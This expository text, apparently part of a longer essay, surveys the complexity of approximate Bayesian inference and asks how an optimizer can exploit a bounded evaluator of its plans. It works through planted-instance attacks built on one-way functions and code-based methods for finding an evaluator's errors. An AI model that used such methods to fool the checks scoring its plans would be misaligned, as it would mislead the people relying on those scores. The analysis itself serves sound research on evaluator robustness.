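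In the example, x1 is true in one of the two satisfying assignments, so the exact probability that it is true is 1/2. If the algorithm returns 0.9, the procedure fixes x1 as true, which leaves only the assignment (true, false, true). The exact probability that x2 is true is now 0, and the procedure correctly sets x2 to false even if the estimate is 0.4. The exact probability for x3 is 1, and the procedure correctly sets x3 to true even if the estimate is 0.6. If the first estimate had been 0.1, the procedure would have found the other solution.

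The procedure writes the fixed values into the formula instead of conditioning on them, so it needs only one evidence node. Kwisthout adds that the theorem holds even if no node has more than three parents. Limiting the network to one evidence node and small probability tables therefore doesn't make the problem tractable.

Randomness doesn't remove the difficulty either. If a fast randomized algorithm gets each estimate right to within the required accuracy 99.9% of the time, all the estimates for a hundred-variable formula are good at least 90% of the time, and the final check catches any wrong assignment. Huggins explains that such an algorithm would put every NP problem in RP, the class of yes/no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes". Complexity theorists have good reason to doubt that RP contains every NP problem.

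The proof builds a new network for every formula, but a deployed evaluator often has one fixed network. We can adapt the proof by moving the formula into the evidence. With twenty variables, there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them and eight ways to place the negations, which makes 9,120 possible clauses. A single fixed network can contain a node for each clause, along with a switch that makes the clause count as true when the switch is off. Anyone who controls the reported switch settings then chooses the formula that the evaluator has to solve. This version needs many evidence nodes.

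The theorem also implies that exploits exist. Suppose one plan yields 1 if X1 is true, and another yields 1 if X1 is false. The evaluator scores the first by its estimate of the probability that X1 is true, and the second by one minus that estimate. If neither plan's score ever exceeded its exact score by a margin m below one half, the evaluator would be the algorithm that the theorem rules out. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time evaluator that accepts such inputs has exploits at every margin below one half. The theorem doesn't imply that these exploits are common or that an optimizer can find them.

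### What sampling can achieve

The theorem concerns probabilities given evidence. Without evidence, forward sampling easily achieves a small absolute error. It draws a value for each node from the probabilities in the tables, parents before children. Repeating this N times gives N samples of the whole network, and the share of samples in which h occurs is an estimate of Pr(h). The variance of this share is at most 1/(4N), so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 1/(4Nε²). For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, 50,000 samples are enough, regardless of the number of variables in the network.

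Sampling does not contradict Cooper's theorem that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. To recover the number of assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula with n variables, sampling must estimate the probability that a random assignment satisfies it with an error below 1/2^(n+1). With forty variables, that takes about 2 × 10^25 draws.

Forward sampling also gives no useful relative approximation, which is an estimate within a fixed factor of the true probability. Suppose a formula with forty variables has one satisfying assignment. Then Pr(Y = true) is 1/2^40, or about one in 10^12, and 50,000 draws will almost certainly include none in which Y is true. The resulting estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error, but it wrongly implies that the formula is unsatisfiable. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a relative approximation unless P = NP, because such an estimate is zero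 exactly when the true probability is zero and would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

A looser factor would not make the problem easier. A network can hold k copies of a formula, each with its own variables. If one copy is true with probability p, all of them are true with probability p^k. For k = 100, an estimate of p^k within a factor of 1,000 gives p within a factor of 1,000^(1/100), or about 1.07. (Huggins goes further and calls relative approximation #P-complete. That is probably too strong, because a randomized algorithm with access to a satisfiability solver can estimate the number of satisfying assignments within any fixed factor, and complexity theorists doubt that it could compute the exact number.)

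Evidence makes an absolute approximation hard as well, because the relevant cases may be rare. Rejection sampling runs forward sampling and discards every case that contradicts the evidence, so it needs about 1/Pr(evidence) draws for each case it keeps. In the fire network, an alarm without smoke has a probability of 0.0177, so 50,000 usable cases require about 2.8 million draws, which is feasible. With forty coins and one solution, a single usable case requires about 10^12 draws. At a million draws per second, that takes about thirteen days. With a hundred coins, it would take about 4 × 10^16 years. An evaluator with a time limit would have to return an answer without having generated a single case that fits the evidence.

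Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of draws a sampling algorithm needs for a given relative error is proportional to one over the probability being estimated, which is unknown at the start. A lower bound on that probability would give a safe number of draws, but the bounds that are easy to compute can overstate the number by a factor of 2^n. Even deciding whether the number is finite is NP-hard, because it requires deciding whether the probability is above zero.

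### Conditions that make approximation feasible

The hardness proofs use tables of zeros and ones, and inference can be much easier in a network with less extreme tables. The local variance bound, B, measures how extreme a network's tables are. Each value of each node has a highest and a lowest probability over all combinations of the parents' values, and B is the largest ratio of highest to lowest. In the fire network B is 9,900, because the probability of an alarm ranges from 0.0001 to 0.99. For a node that computes a logical "and", the ratio is 1/0, so B is infinite.

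Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, proved that a randomized algorithm can efficiently approximate inference in networks without extreme probabilities. Their algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting, which holds the evidence nodes at their observed values, draws all the others, and weights each case by the probability of the observed values given their parents. This discards no cases, but a rare case with a very large weight can dominate the estimate. If the probability of each observed value varies by at most a factor of B across settings of its parents, then with k evidence nodes the largest weight is at most B^k times the smallest, and the number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to B^k. With B = 2, that factor is 32 for five evidence nodes and about 10^12 for forty.

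The number of evidence nodes therefore matters as much as the tables. Kwisthout reports that for any B above 1, approximation remains NP-hard if the number of evidence nodes is unlimited, since many weak observations can together act like one decisive one. If there are few evidence nodes, only the tables of the evidence and query nodes need to be moderate, and the rest of the network may contain strict logic. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy", which summarizes the hardness proofs well but leaves out the effect of accumulated evidence.

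Dagum and Chavez had earlier found a different condition. Their algorithm is a form of MCMC in which the random walk moves between complete assignments by changing one variable at a time. Its running time is polynomial if the network's dependence value grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of nodes. The dependence value measures the strength of the network's dependencies, given the evidence, and is the product of one ratio for each node. This condition is much stricter than a limit on B, since fifty nodes that each contribute a ratio of 2 give a dependence value of 2^50, or about 10^15. It is also hard to check in advance because, as Kwisthout notes, computing the dependence value normally requires the posteriors that the algorithm is meant to approximate.

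Kwisthout combines these results in a parameterized analysis of which quantities must stay within fixed limits for a randomized algorithm to run in polynomial time. In the table, a marginal probability is one without evidence, and a conditional probability is one given evidence. "No" means that no such algorithm exists unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

| Quantities within fixed limits | Marginal, absolute error | Marginal, relative error | Conditional, absolute error | Conditional, relative error |
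|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parents, but not the error | no | no | no | no |
| Error | yes | no | no | no |
| Error, number of parents and number of evidence nodes | not applicable | not applicable | no | no |
| Error and rarity of the evidence | not applicable | not applicable | yes | open |
| Error, local variance bound and number of evidence nodes | not applicable | not applicable | yes | yes |
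| Error and dependence value | not applicable | not applicable | yes | yes |

Kwisthout leaves open the cell for relative error when the evidence is not rare, but a construction he uses for another case appears to settle it. If we add an isolated fair coin to the network and make "heads" the evidence, the evidence has probability one half but doesn't change any other probability. The problem is then the same as relative approximation without evidence, which is NP-hard.

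His overview also lists conditional approximation as feasible whenever the posterior probability in question is not small. That holds if the algorithm can already draw cases from the posterior, but drawing them can be the hard part. For example, X1 could have a noisy copy, H, which is true with probability 0.9 when X1 is true and 0.1 when X1 is false. The posterior probability of H would always lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so it would never be small. Yet a good estimate of it would still show which value of X1 to fix, and Dagum and Luby's procedure would work as before.

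### Treewidth and exact inference

Exact inference is feasible under a different condition, which concerns the network's shape rather than the numbers in its tables. The relevant measure is treewidth. To find it, we connect every pair of nodes that share a child, ignore the directions of the arrows, and add edges until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group of mutually connected nodes, when the added edges are chosen to make that group as small as possible.

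A chain has a treewidth of 1. The fire network has a treewidth of 2, because Fire, Tampering and Alarm are all connected. The seven-node network for the example formula has a treewidth of 4. For yes/no variables, the number of steps in exact inference is roughly the number of nodes times 2^(treewidth + 1). With a hundred nodes, that is about 400 steps for a chain, about 200 million for a treewidth of 20, and more than 10^32 if every node is connected to every other.

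If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, low treewidth is also necessary for efficient inference with arbitrary probability tables. The hypothesis is that solving satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag published the proof in 2010, and Kwisthout (2015) cites it in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*. Inference in a network of high treewidth may still be easy for particular tables. For example, it is trivial in a dense network if no node's table depends on its parents.

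Inference can be hard even with few variables if each variable has many values. Ten variables with a thousand values each have 10^30 combinations. In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) prove that inference, parameterized by the number of variables, is complete for a class they call W[1]PP. This is evidence that the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of variables. Merging many yes/no variables into a few large ones is therefore unlikely to remove the difficulty.

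*9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, stresses that these are worst-case results. Real networks often have structure that an algorithm can exploit. A treewidth of 20 is manageable, and a designer can bound the treewidth before the evaluator is used. That bound holds for all evidence, including evidence supplied by an optimizer, whereas the rarity of the evidence can change with every input.

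### Finding the best explanation or plan is harder still

So far the algorithm has only had to evaluate a given event, but a planner must also search for the best option. The corresponding problem for belief networks, called MAP (maximum a posteriori), is to find the most probable values of a chosen set of variables, given the evidence.

If the chosen set includes every unobserved variable, the problem is to find the most probable complete description. The crude evaluator of the fire network solved this problem and then treated the answer as certain. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, published in 1994, showed that this problem is intractable in general. A crude approximation can therefore be as infeasible to compute as the exact posterior it was meant to replace. Deciding whether any complete description has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, according to Kwisthout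 and de Campos. A proposed description is easy to check, because its probability is a single product of table entries.

MAP becomes harder when some variables are neither observed nor chosen, because checking a single candidate requires summing over them. In the example formula, suppose a planner controls x1 and x3 while a coin determines x2. Setting both x1 and x3 to true satisfies the formula half the time, as does setting both to false. The other two settings never satisfy it. As the numbers of controlled and chance variables grow, the number of plans to search grows exponentially, and so does the number of chance outcomes to count when scoring each plan.

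Park and Darwiche proved in 2004 that this form of MAP is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose proposed answers are easy to check with the help of a machine that solves majority problems instantly. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, MAP is therefore harder than inference. It remains NP-hard even in a polytree, a network without loops when the arrows' directions are ignored, where inference is easy if nodes have few parents. An evaluator that can score any single plan accurately may therefore still have no feasible way to find the best one. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, proved that finding or approximating the best explanation stays NP-hard even with the kind of bounds on probabilities that make inference feasible in Dagum and Luby's algorithm.

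Kwisthout's 2015 paper distinguishes four ways to approximate the best explanation. An algorithm might find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest, one that agrees with the best explanation on many variables, or one that ranks among the top few. It might also find the best explanation only with a certain probability. All four are intractable in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that its answer matches the best explanation on even one variable.

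The fourth kind of approximation has an important exception. A randomized algorithm can succeed on a constrained version of MAP, even in networks of high treewidth, if the best explanation is highly probable. An explanation with a probability of 0.8 appears in about four of every five draws from the posterior, so repeated draws soon identify it. But if the best explanation has a probability of one in a trillion and many others are nearly as probable, sampling gives almost no indication of which is best.

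### The dispute in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists often model perception, language learning and decision-making as Bayesian inference, and critics have objected that a brain could not carry out NP-hard computations. Many modellers replied that the brain only needs to approximate them. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij agree that brains probably use quick and inexact algorithms, but deny that inexactness alone makes the computation tractable. Their main example is the search for the most probable explanation, where even finding an explanation close to the best is NP-hard.

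The modellers could point out that their approximate algorithms often ran fast and gave good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the model is meant to cover every possible input, while the algorithm performs well only on some. They want modellers to identify those inputs and state the restriction as part of the theory. A modeller might propose that people reason only about domains whose networks have low treewidth. Exact inference would then be tractable too, so the tractability would come from the restriction rather than the approximation.

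Their mathematical point is sound, but the example of low treewidth makes approximation look less useful than it is. Forward sampling estimates marginal probabilities in any network, although computing them exactly is #P-hard. Approximation is feasible even for conditional probabilities when table entries are moderate and there are few evidence nodes. Kwisthout notes in a later survey that exact inference remains PP-hard even with table entries arbitrarily close to one half. Approximation therefore extends the range of tractable problems, but conditional probabilities still require some restriction on the inputs.

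Part of the disagreement is about what "approximating Bayes" means. Computer scientists usually mean that the answer lies within a guaranteed distance of the correct one. Bayesian modellers often mean an algorithm such as MCMC, which would reach the correct answer if it ran for long enough. Kwisthout (2015) observes that adding a clock makes such an algorithm always stop in polynomial time, but its answer may then be wrong. The hardness theorems don't refute the claim that a brain runs an algorithm of this kind. However, we can predict little from that claim about the brain's answers on difficult inputs, where the algorithm may stop far from the posterior.

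Approximate inference can still be useful if difficult inputs are rare. Kwisthout acknowledges that approximate algorithms often seem to do a reasonable job in networks of high treewidth, though in 2015 he knew of no firm theory that explained when they would. Difficult inputs may be rare enough for a model of human perception, since natural scenes are not usually selected for their computational difficulty. But when an optimizer puts pressure on an evaluator, its search determines which inputs the evaluator receives, so we can't assume that difficult ones will be rare.

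## Does worst-case hardness matter when the optimizer chooses the case?

Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that exploits exist unless P = NP, but not that anyone can find them. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, point out that the worst cases of an NP-complete problem may be extremely rare, and that a great many such problems have known algorithms that are fast on average. An evaluator that errs only on inputs nobody can construct would be safe for most purposes.

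### Hard cases that nobody can find

Average-case complexity studies how hard a problem is on inputs drawn from a given distribution. The relevant distributions are usually samplable, meaning that a fast randomized program can generate inputs from them. An optimizer with limited computing power can't be expected to produce inputs from any other kind of distribution.

In 1986 Leonid Levin proposed a definition of "easy on average". It requires an algorithm for which, for some constant c > 0, the chance of needing more than T steps on a random input of length n is at most a polynomial in n divided by T^c. Slower inputs must therefore be rarer. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain in *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) why the definition doesn't simply limit the average running time, since such a limit can hold on one machine and fail on a slower one. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input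 of length n except one, which takes 2^n. The average over all 2^n inputs is about n². On a machine that needs the square of the time, the slow input takes 4^n steps, and the average rises to more than 2^n because of that one input.

Nobody knows which hard problems are also hard on average. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians have proved. He imagines a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with problems that Gauss can't solve. The teacher corresponds to the optimizer and Gauss to the evaluator.

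| World | What is true there | What the optimizer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | nothing, because fast algorithms solve every NP problem |
| Heuristica | hard cases exist, but finding them is also hard | find hard cases only at great cost |
| Pessiland | feasible sources produce hard cases, but one-way functions do not exist | pose hard cases without knowing the answers |
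| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | pose hard cases and know the answers |
| Cryptomania | public-key cryptography exists | also agree on the answers with an accomplice over a public channel |

The objection is right in Heuristica, where the teacher might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that he can't solve in a month. The objection is also right that an optimizer may fail to recognize an error it has found if it has no more computing power than the evaluator and no other source of information about the exact score.

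Even Heuristica gives limited protection when each case builds on the answer to the last. Impagliazzo supposes that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. If the first problem takes time T to think up and 2T to solve, and its solution suggests the second, then the second has taken 3T to think up and will take 6T to solve. The solving time triples with every round, reaching about 118,000T for the eleventh problem. An optimizer that works in a loop with the evaluator could therefore produce cases that are infeasible to solve after a few rounds.

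If we are not in Algorithmica or Heuristica, even simple random sampling can produce hard cases. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if any samplable source produces hard NP problems, then certain problems, including versions of tiling and graph colouring, are hard on inputs drawn by a simple random rule. Bogdanov and Trevisan caution that researchers don't yet have the techniques to apply this theory to most natural problems, so a designer can't use it to determine whether a particular evaluator faces hard inputs in ordinary use.

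### An instance built around a known answer

An optimizer can know the solution to a hard problem without solving it, by choosing the solution first and building the problem from it. Cryptographers call such a problem a planted instance, and one-way functions provide a way to build one. A function f is one-way if f(x) is fast to compute from x, but no fast algorithm given f(x) for a random x can find an input with that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because multiplication is fast and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product.

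Suppose f is one-way and also one-to-one. The optimizer attacks an evaluator as follows.

1. It draws a random string of bits, x, and computes y = f(x).
2. It draws a second random string, r, of the same length. The 1s in r select some of the bits of x. Let b be 1 if the selected bits have an odd sum, and 0 if the sum is even. For example, if x = 10110 and r = 11001, then r selects the first, second and fifth bits of x, which are 1, 0 and 0. Their sum is odd, so b = 1.
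3. It shows the evaluator y and r, and offers a plan that pays 1 if b is the opposite of its actual value. In the example, the plan pays 1 if b = 0.

Since f is one-to-one, y determines x, and x and r determine b. The exact posterior therefore assigns probability 1 to b = 1, and the plan's exact score is 0. Oded Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that no fast algorithm can predict b from y and r noticeably better than a coin toss. A bounded evaluator that judges its own ignorance correctly will put the probability at 1/2 and score the plan at 0.5. It will then choose this plan over a safe one worth 0.4, and get 0.

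An efficient evaluator can't reduce its average overstatement by reporting something other than 1/2. Let p be its average estimate, over random instances, of the probability that b = 1. This average must be almost the same whether b is really 1 or 0, because otherwise the estimates would help to predict b. When b = 0, the optimizer bets on 1 and the average overstatement is p. When b = 1, it bets on 0 and the average overstatement is 1 − p. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is about 1/2 whatever the value of p. The optimizer doesn't need to know the evaluator's algorithm or query it.

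The overstatement can be much larger if the plan depends on several such bits. Suppose a plan yields −100 if ten hidden bits, from ten separate pairs of x and r, match a stated pattern, and 1 otherwise. A calibrated but bounded evaluator puts the probability of a match at 1/1,024 and scores the plan at about 0.90. The optimizer knows all ten bits and chooses the pattern to match them, so the exact score is −100. Armstrong's argument that a catastrophic loss would veto a plan doesn't help here, because the optimizer could offset a larger loss by adding more bits.

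The optimizer uses no more computing power than the evaluator. Its only advantage is that it chooses x first and then produces y from it. Impagliazzo and Levin, paraphrasing earlier work, distinguish problems that are hard for someone else from problems that are hard for oneself. Here the problem is hard for the evaluator, which sees only y, but not for the optimizer, which already has x.

The attack requires y to determine b, which may fail if the one-way function is not one-to-one. The optimizer can get around this with a method from Impagliazzo and Levin. Along with y, it reveals a short random fingerprint of x, long enough to distinguish x from the other inputs that produce y but too short to make x easier to find.

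The larger assumption is that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe it as a long-standing open question whether P ≠ NP would be enough to guarantee that one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that confidence in the hardness of factoring rested on researchers' failure to find a good method in twenty years. But Bogdanov and Trevisan also note that encryption and digital signatures are impossible without one-way functions, so anyone who trusts those tools already accepts the assumption.

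### Finding errors without recognising them

Planting an instance normally takes deliberate design, so a program that only generates candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one is unlikely to do it by accident. Selecting by score can still lead such a program to the evaluator's errors, as happened with the building-management program in the fire network.

Levin's definition of "easy on average" can be used to estimate how much computing an evaluator needs when an optimizer chooses its inputs. Impagliazzo shows that a problem is easy in this sense exactly when some algorithm solves it with an adjustable failure rate, δ. The algorithm answers correctly or returns "?", returns "?" on at most a fraction δ of random inputs, and runs in time polynomial in the input size n and 1/δ. If an optimizer tries N candidates, the evaluator needs δ to be well below 1/N to avoid failures altogether. If the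 running time grows with the square of 1/δ, searching ten times as many candidates requires a hundred times as much computing per candidate.

This calculation assumes that the evaluator can tell when it has failed and that the source of candidates stays fixed. Many practical evaluators return a number in every case, so when they fail, they give a wrong score with no sign of failure. The source also changes, because once the optimizer selects by score, the plans that reach the user come from a new distribution that depends on the evaluator. A designer can build an evaluator that does well on that distribution, but the optimizer will then select different plans.

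Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that if P ≠ NP, no single fast evaluator for an NP-complete problem can do well on every samplable distribution. Their proof shows how to use an algorithm's own code to find its errors. For example, if a fast program meant to decide whether formulas are satisfiable sometimes errs, its code can be used to find formulas it gets wrong.

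1. Turn B into a search program, S. When B answers "yes" to a formula, S fixes the first variable as true and then as false, and asks B about both shortened formulas. If either gets a "yes", S continues with that one. If both get a "no", B has contradicted itself, and S outputs all three formulas. If S fixes every variable, it checks the resulting assignment.
2. For a given length n, consider the claim that some satisfiable formula of that length defeats S. A short proof would consist of the formula and a satisfying assignment, so the claim is an NP statement and we can write it as a formula, φ. At every length where S fails, φ is satisfiable.
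3. Run S on φ. If B answers "no", it is wrong about φ. If S gets stuck, it outputs three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one of them. If S succeeds, its assignment spells out a satisfiable formula that defeats S. Running S on that formula must then end in a wrong "no" or in three contradictory answers.

The procedure outputs at most three formulas, and B errs on at least one, but the procedure doesn't always identify which. An optimizer can still use them by offering two plans for each formula: one worth 1 if the formula is satisfiable, and one worth 1 if it is not. An evaluator that relies on B gives one plan in each pair a score of 1. At least one of these top-scoring plans is worth 0, so choosing one at random has at least a one-in-three chance of producing an exploit of the largest possible size. For randomized programs, Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and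 Ta-Shma's paper* raises the guaranteed error rate from just under 1/6 to just under 1/3.

This attack does not require one-way functions, but the optimizer needs B's code, and φ is long because it describes an entire run of S. Gutfreund and colleagues report that Atserias later showed that queries to B are enough when B is a small circuit. The distribution of hard formulas also differs from one program to another, so the theorem does not provide a single source that defeats every program. It does rule out certifying a fast evaluator by showing that it does well on every source that could arise in practice.

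### When can a bounded evaluator predict every feasible source?

One-way functions suffice for planting. Impagliazzo and Levin proposed a strong converse, which they called universal extrapolation. If one-way functions do not exist, a single fast algorithm can predict almost any sequence that a feasible source generates, about as well as Bayesian inference would.

Their ideal predictor is a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. A universal computer runs random bits as a program for T steps, and M_T(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. The predicted probability that the bit after x is 1 is M_T(x1) / M_T(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. One-way functions fail to exist exactly when a fast algorithm can estimate M_T(x) to within a factor of 1 + ε for all but about an ε fraction of the strings from any unknown source that runs in time T.

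One direction resembles the planted bet. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to every efficient observer without its secret key. Suppose a source publishes the outputs for a 128-bit key. Each output bit rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after 200 bits almost certainly only one key fits. An exact Bayesian who knew the method would then predict every later bit with near certainty, while a bounded evaluator would still assign probability 1/2 to each new bit after a million bits.

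Conversely, suppose that every easily computed function is easy to invert on typical outputs. One such function maps programs to the sequences they produce. Inverting it on the observed sequence gives a program that could have produced the data. If the inverter returns one of these programs almost at random, that program is a sample from the posterior, and running it further gives a prediction.

Impagliazzo and Levin left the details for a later paper. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, gave what they call the first written proof and bounded the prediction error. If d bits describe the source, the universal distribution gives it a weight of at least about 2^−d. The KL divergence from the source's true distribution to the predictor's, summed over the whole sequence, is therefore at most about d bits, which averages to at most about d/m bits per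 symbol over m symbols. For a source with a 1,000-bit description and a sequence of 100,000 symbols, this bound is about 0.01 bits per symbol, up to a constant factor.

For typical outputs of feasible sources, one-way functions are thus the only obstacle to fast Bayesian prediction. Impagliazzo and Levin conclude that any given level of technology is "capable of either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both". Hard problems can still exist in Pessiland. If a source there printed formulas that nobody can solve, an evaluator could predict which formulas it would print next and still be unable to tell whether any of them is satisfiable.

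Some approximations would still be unsafe in a world without one-way functions. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that records a set of items and sometimes gives a false positive, wrongly reporting that an item is in the set. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that, without one-way functions, a single fast adversary can find false positives for any Bloom filter that saves a significant amount of space. One-way functions let an optimizer hide answers from an evaluator, but they can also help make the evaluator's errors hard to find.

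The earlier algorithm works on average over the secrets a source might contain. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, make a stronger assumption, that a fast algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string. They show that efficient prediction is then possible for every source with a short description and a limited running time, whatever its secret.

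The same paper has a theorem that needs no unproven assumption. A polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit of a sequence to any fixed accuracy if and only if a time-limited code can compress the sequence, block by block, to nearly its entropy. Hirahara and Nanashima also construct one family of algorithms that succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does, though they concede that it may be too slow for practical use. The pseudorandom source's output fails this compression condition. Its key and method together give a short description of the whole output, but no efficient predictor can find that description from the early blocks.

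Whether Pessiland can be ruled out matters for the choice between the two attacks. If it can, any world with feasible sources of hard cases also has one-way functions, so an optimizer that can pose hard cases can also plant them. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) reduces the question to how hard it is to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits most of a set of labelled examples. The parameter ℓ measures how much outside advice an algorithm needs to generate the examples. NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the length within a factor of ℓ raised to a power slightly below 1. One-way functions exist exactly when the task remains hard for a factor of a constant times ℓ. Pessiland can exist only if the task is hard for the first factor but not for the second. Hirahara and Nanashima take the narrow gap as a sign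 that Pessiland is very unlikely, but they think closing it will take new ideas.

### Posterior sampling with diffusion models

The same obstacle affects diffusion models, which are widely used. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns a distribution, usually of images, by learning to remove noise. At each noise level it approximates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. Starting from pure noise and following the scores produces a new image in polynomial time. Many applications, such as filling in the missing part of a photograph or reconstructing a medical scan from a few measurements, instead require a sample from the posterior over images given the measurements.

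Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, consider an image x with d coordinates and m noisy linear measurements of it, y = Ax + noise. They call a distribution well-modelled if a network of polynomial size computes its scores accurately at every relevant noise level, which makes ordinary sampling fast. They prove that if one-way functions exist, then for every m between d^0.01 and d/2 there is a well-modelled distribution and a measurement matrix A for which posterior sampling takes more than polynomial time. This holds even if the sampler is allowed to fail on 10% of measurements and, on the rest, its samples need only lie within a distance of 0.1 of true posterior samples 90% of the time.

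A natural first attempt at the proof uses images made of a random string s followed by f(s), where f is a one-way function. Such images are easy to generate, and sampling the first half given the second would invert f. But at intermediate noise levels, many strings contribute to the score, and a small network may be unable to compute it, so the difficulty might lie in the model rather than the posterior. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding f(s) more carefully.

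1. For each bit of s, the image has a coordinate drawn from a normal distribution around +R or −R, where R is large. The sign of the coordinate reveals the bit.
2. For each bit of f(s), the image has a coordinate drawn from a normal distribution restricted to a grid. If the spacing is 0.1, one value of the bit allows 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the other allows 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on.
3. When the noise is much larger than the spacing, the two grids look the same. The coordinates are then nearly independent of one another, so the scores are easy to compute. When the noise is very small, rounding to the nearest allowed value identifies the bit, and the scores are again easy to compute. A network of polynomial size can therefore represent the distribution.
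4. The measurement reports only the grid coordinates, with too little noise to confuse the grids. To invert f on a string z, draw grid values that encode z, add the measurement noise, and give the result to the posterior sampler. The signs of the first coordinates in its output spell out an input that f maps to z.

A fast posterior sampler would invert f in this way at least a quarter of the time, which is impossible if f is one-way. Under the stronger assumption that some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, the sampler needs time exponential in m, so rejection sampling is close to the best general method.

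Unlike Dagum and Luby's theorem, Gupta and colleagues' theorem concerns typical cases. The measurements that defeat the sampler come from the model's own distribution, so an optimizer can produce them by generating an image and measuring it. It already has the hidden half because it generated the whole image. The distribution is artificial, and the theorem does not show that a model trained on photographs or scans contains a one-way function. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that existing approximate samplers have given promising results. The theorem rules out a method that is fast and accurate for every well-modelled distribution, so good scores alone do not guarantee a good posterior.

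### Can the evaluator distrust the sender?

So far the evaluator has treated x as a random string, although the optimizer chose what to offer after seeing x. A better evaluator would consider who chose the case and why. Suppose the evaluator in the planted bet believes there is a probability q that the sender knows the hidden bit and always offers the losing side, and that otherwise the offer is random. Its chance of winning is then (1 − q)/2, so if the safe plan is worth 0.4, it should decline the bet whenever q is above 0.2. The evaluator can defeat the attack this way without being able to invert f.

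The evaluator would do better still if it could work out what the sender knows, and in Pessiland it could. Impagliazzo points out that a program for generating solved problems is a function from random bits to problems. If that function is easy to invert, the evaluator can recover the random bits and with them the solution. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 paper extends this to senders that change their behaviour. It models the sender as a source that starts with a secret state of s bits, produces a sample, updates the state and repeats. An efficient algorithm can learn to predict every unknown source of this kind if and only if one-way functions do not exist. To predict within a distance ε in all but a fraction δ of the rounds, it needs about s/(ε²δ) rounds. For a 100-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 100,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. If one-way functions do exist, the evaluator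 may be unable to work out what the sender knows even with the sender's complete source code, because the secret is in the random bits.

The evaluator is then left with a general suspicion, which falls on honest senders too. Suppose a plan yields 1 if b = 1 and −100 if b = 0. Honest senders know x and offer the plan only when b = 1. Hostile senders offer it only when b = 0. The evaluator sees y and r in both cases, and no efficient test can tell the two kinds of offer apart. Any rule that it can compute will therefore accept good and bad offers at practically the same rate, a. If a fraction h of the senders are honest, the average gain for each offer is

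a × [h − 100(1 − h)].

The bracket is positive only if h is above 100/101, or about 99%. If 98% of the senders are honest, accepting plans at any positive rate loses money on average, so the evaluator should reject everything, turning down 98 good plans in every hundred to avoid two bad ones. Other information about a sender, such as a record of good advice, can raise h for that sender, but a patient optimizer can build such a record before sending the planted case.

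Honest senders can sometimes avoid rejection by revealing x. The evaluator computes f(x), compares it with y and works out b. This works because there is a short proof of the plan's merit. Many good plans have no such proof. If a plan is good because some event has a probability of 0.7 in a large network, given evidence too rare for sampling, complexity theorists don't expect a short proof of that fact to exist in general. The evaluator has to reject such a plan along with the planted ones, even when the sender is honest and right.

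## Where do variational and sampling methods go wrong, and how does a search find it?

An optimizer seldom needs a planted instance, because variational inference and sampling also make errors on ordinary problems that contain no hidden secret. Variational methods often treat risks as independent when they would occur together, and sampling methods ignore any possibility that the draws missed. A search for high scores tends to find both kinds of error.

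### The variational objective

Let θ stand for the unknown quantities, y for the evidence and p for the exact posterior p(θ | y). Variational inference usually chooses the q in its simple family with the smallest KL(q‖p). It can't compute this divergence directly, because that would require p(y), the probability of the evidence, which is the intractable sum. But the following identity holds for every q:

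log p(y) = ELBO(q) + KL(q‖p), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(θ, y) − log q(θ)].

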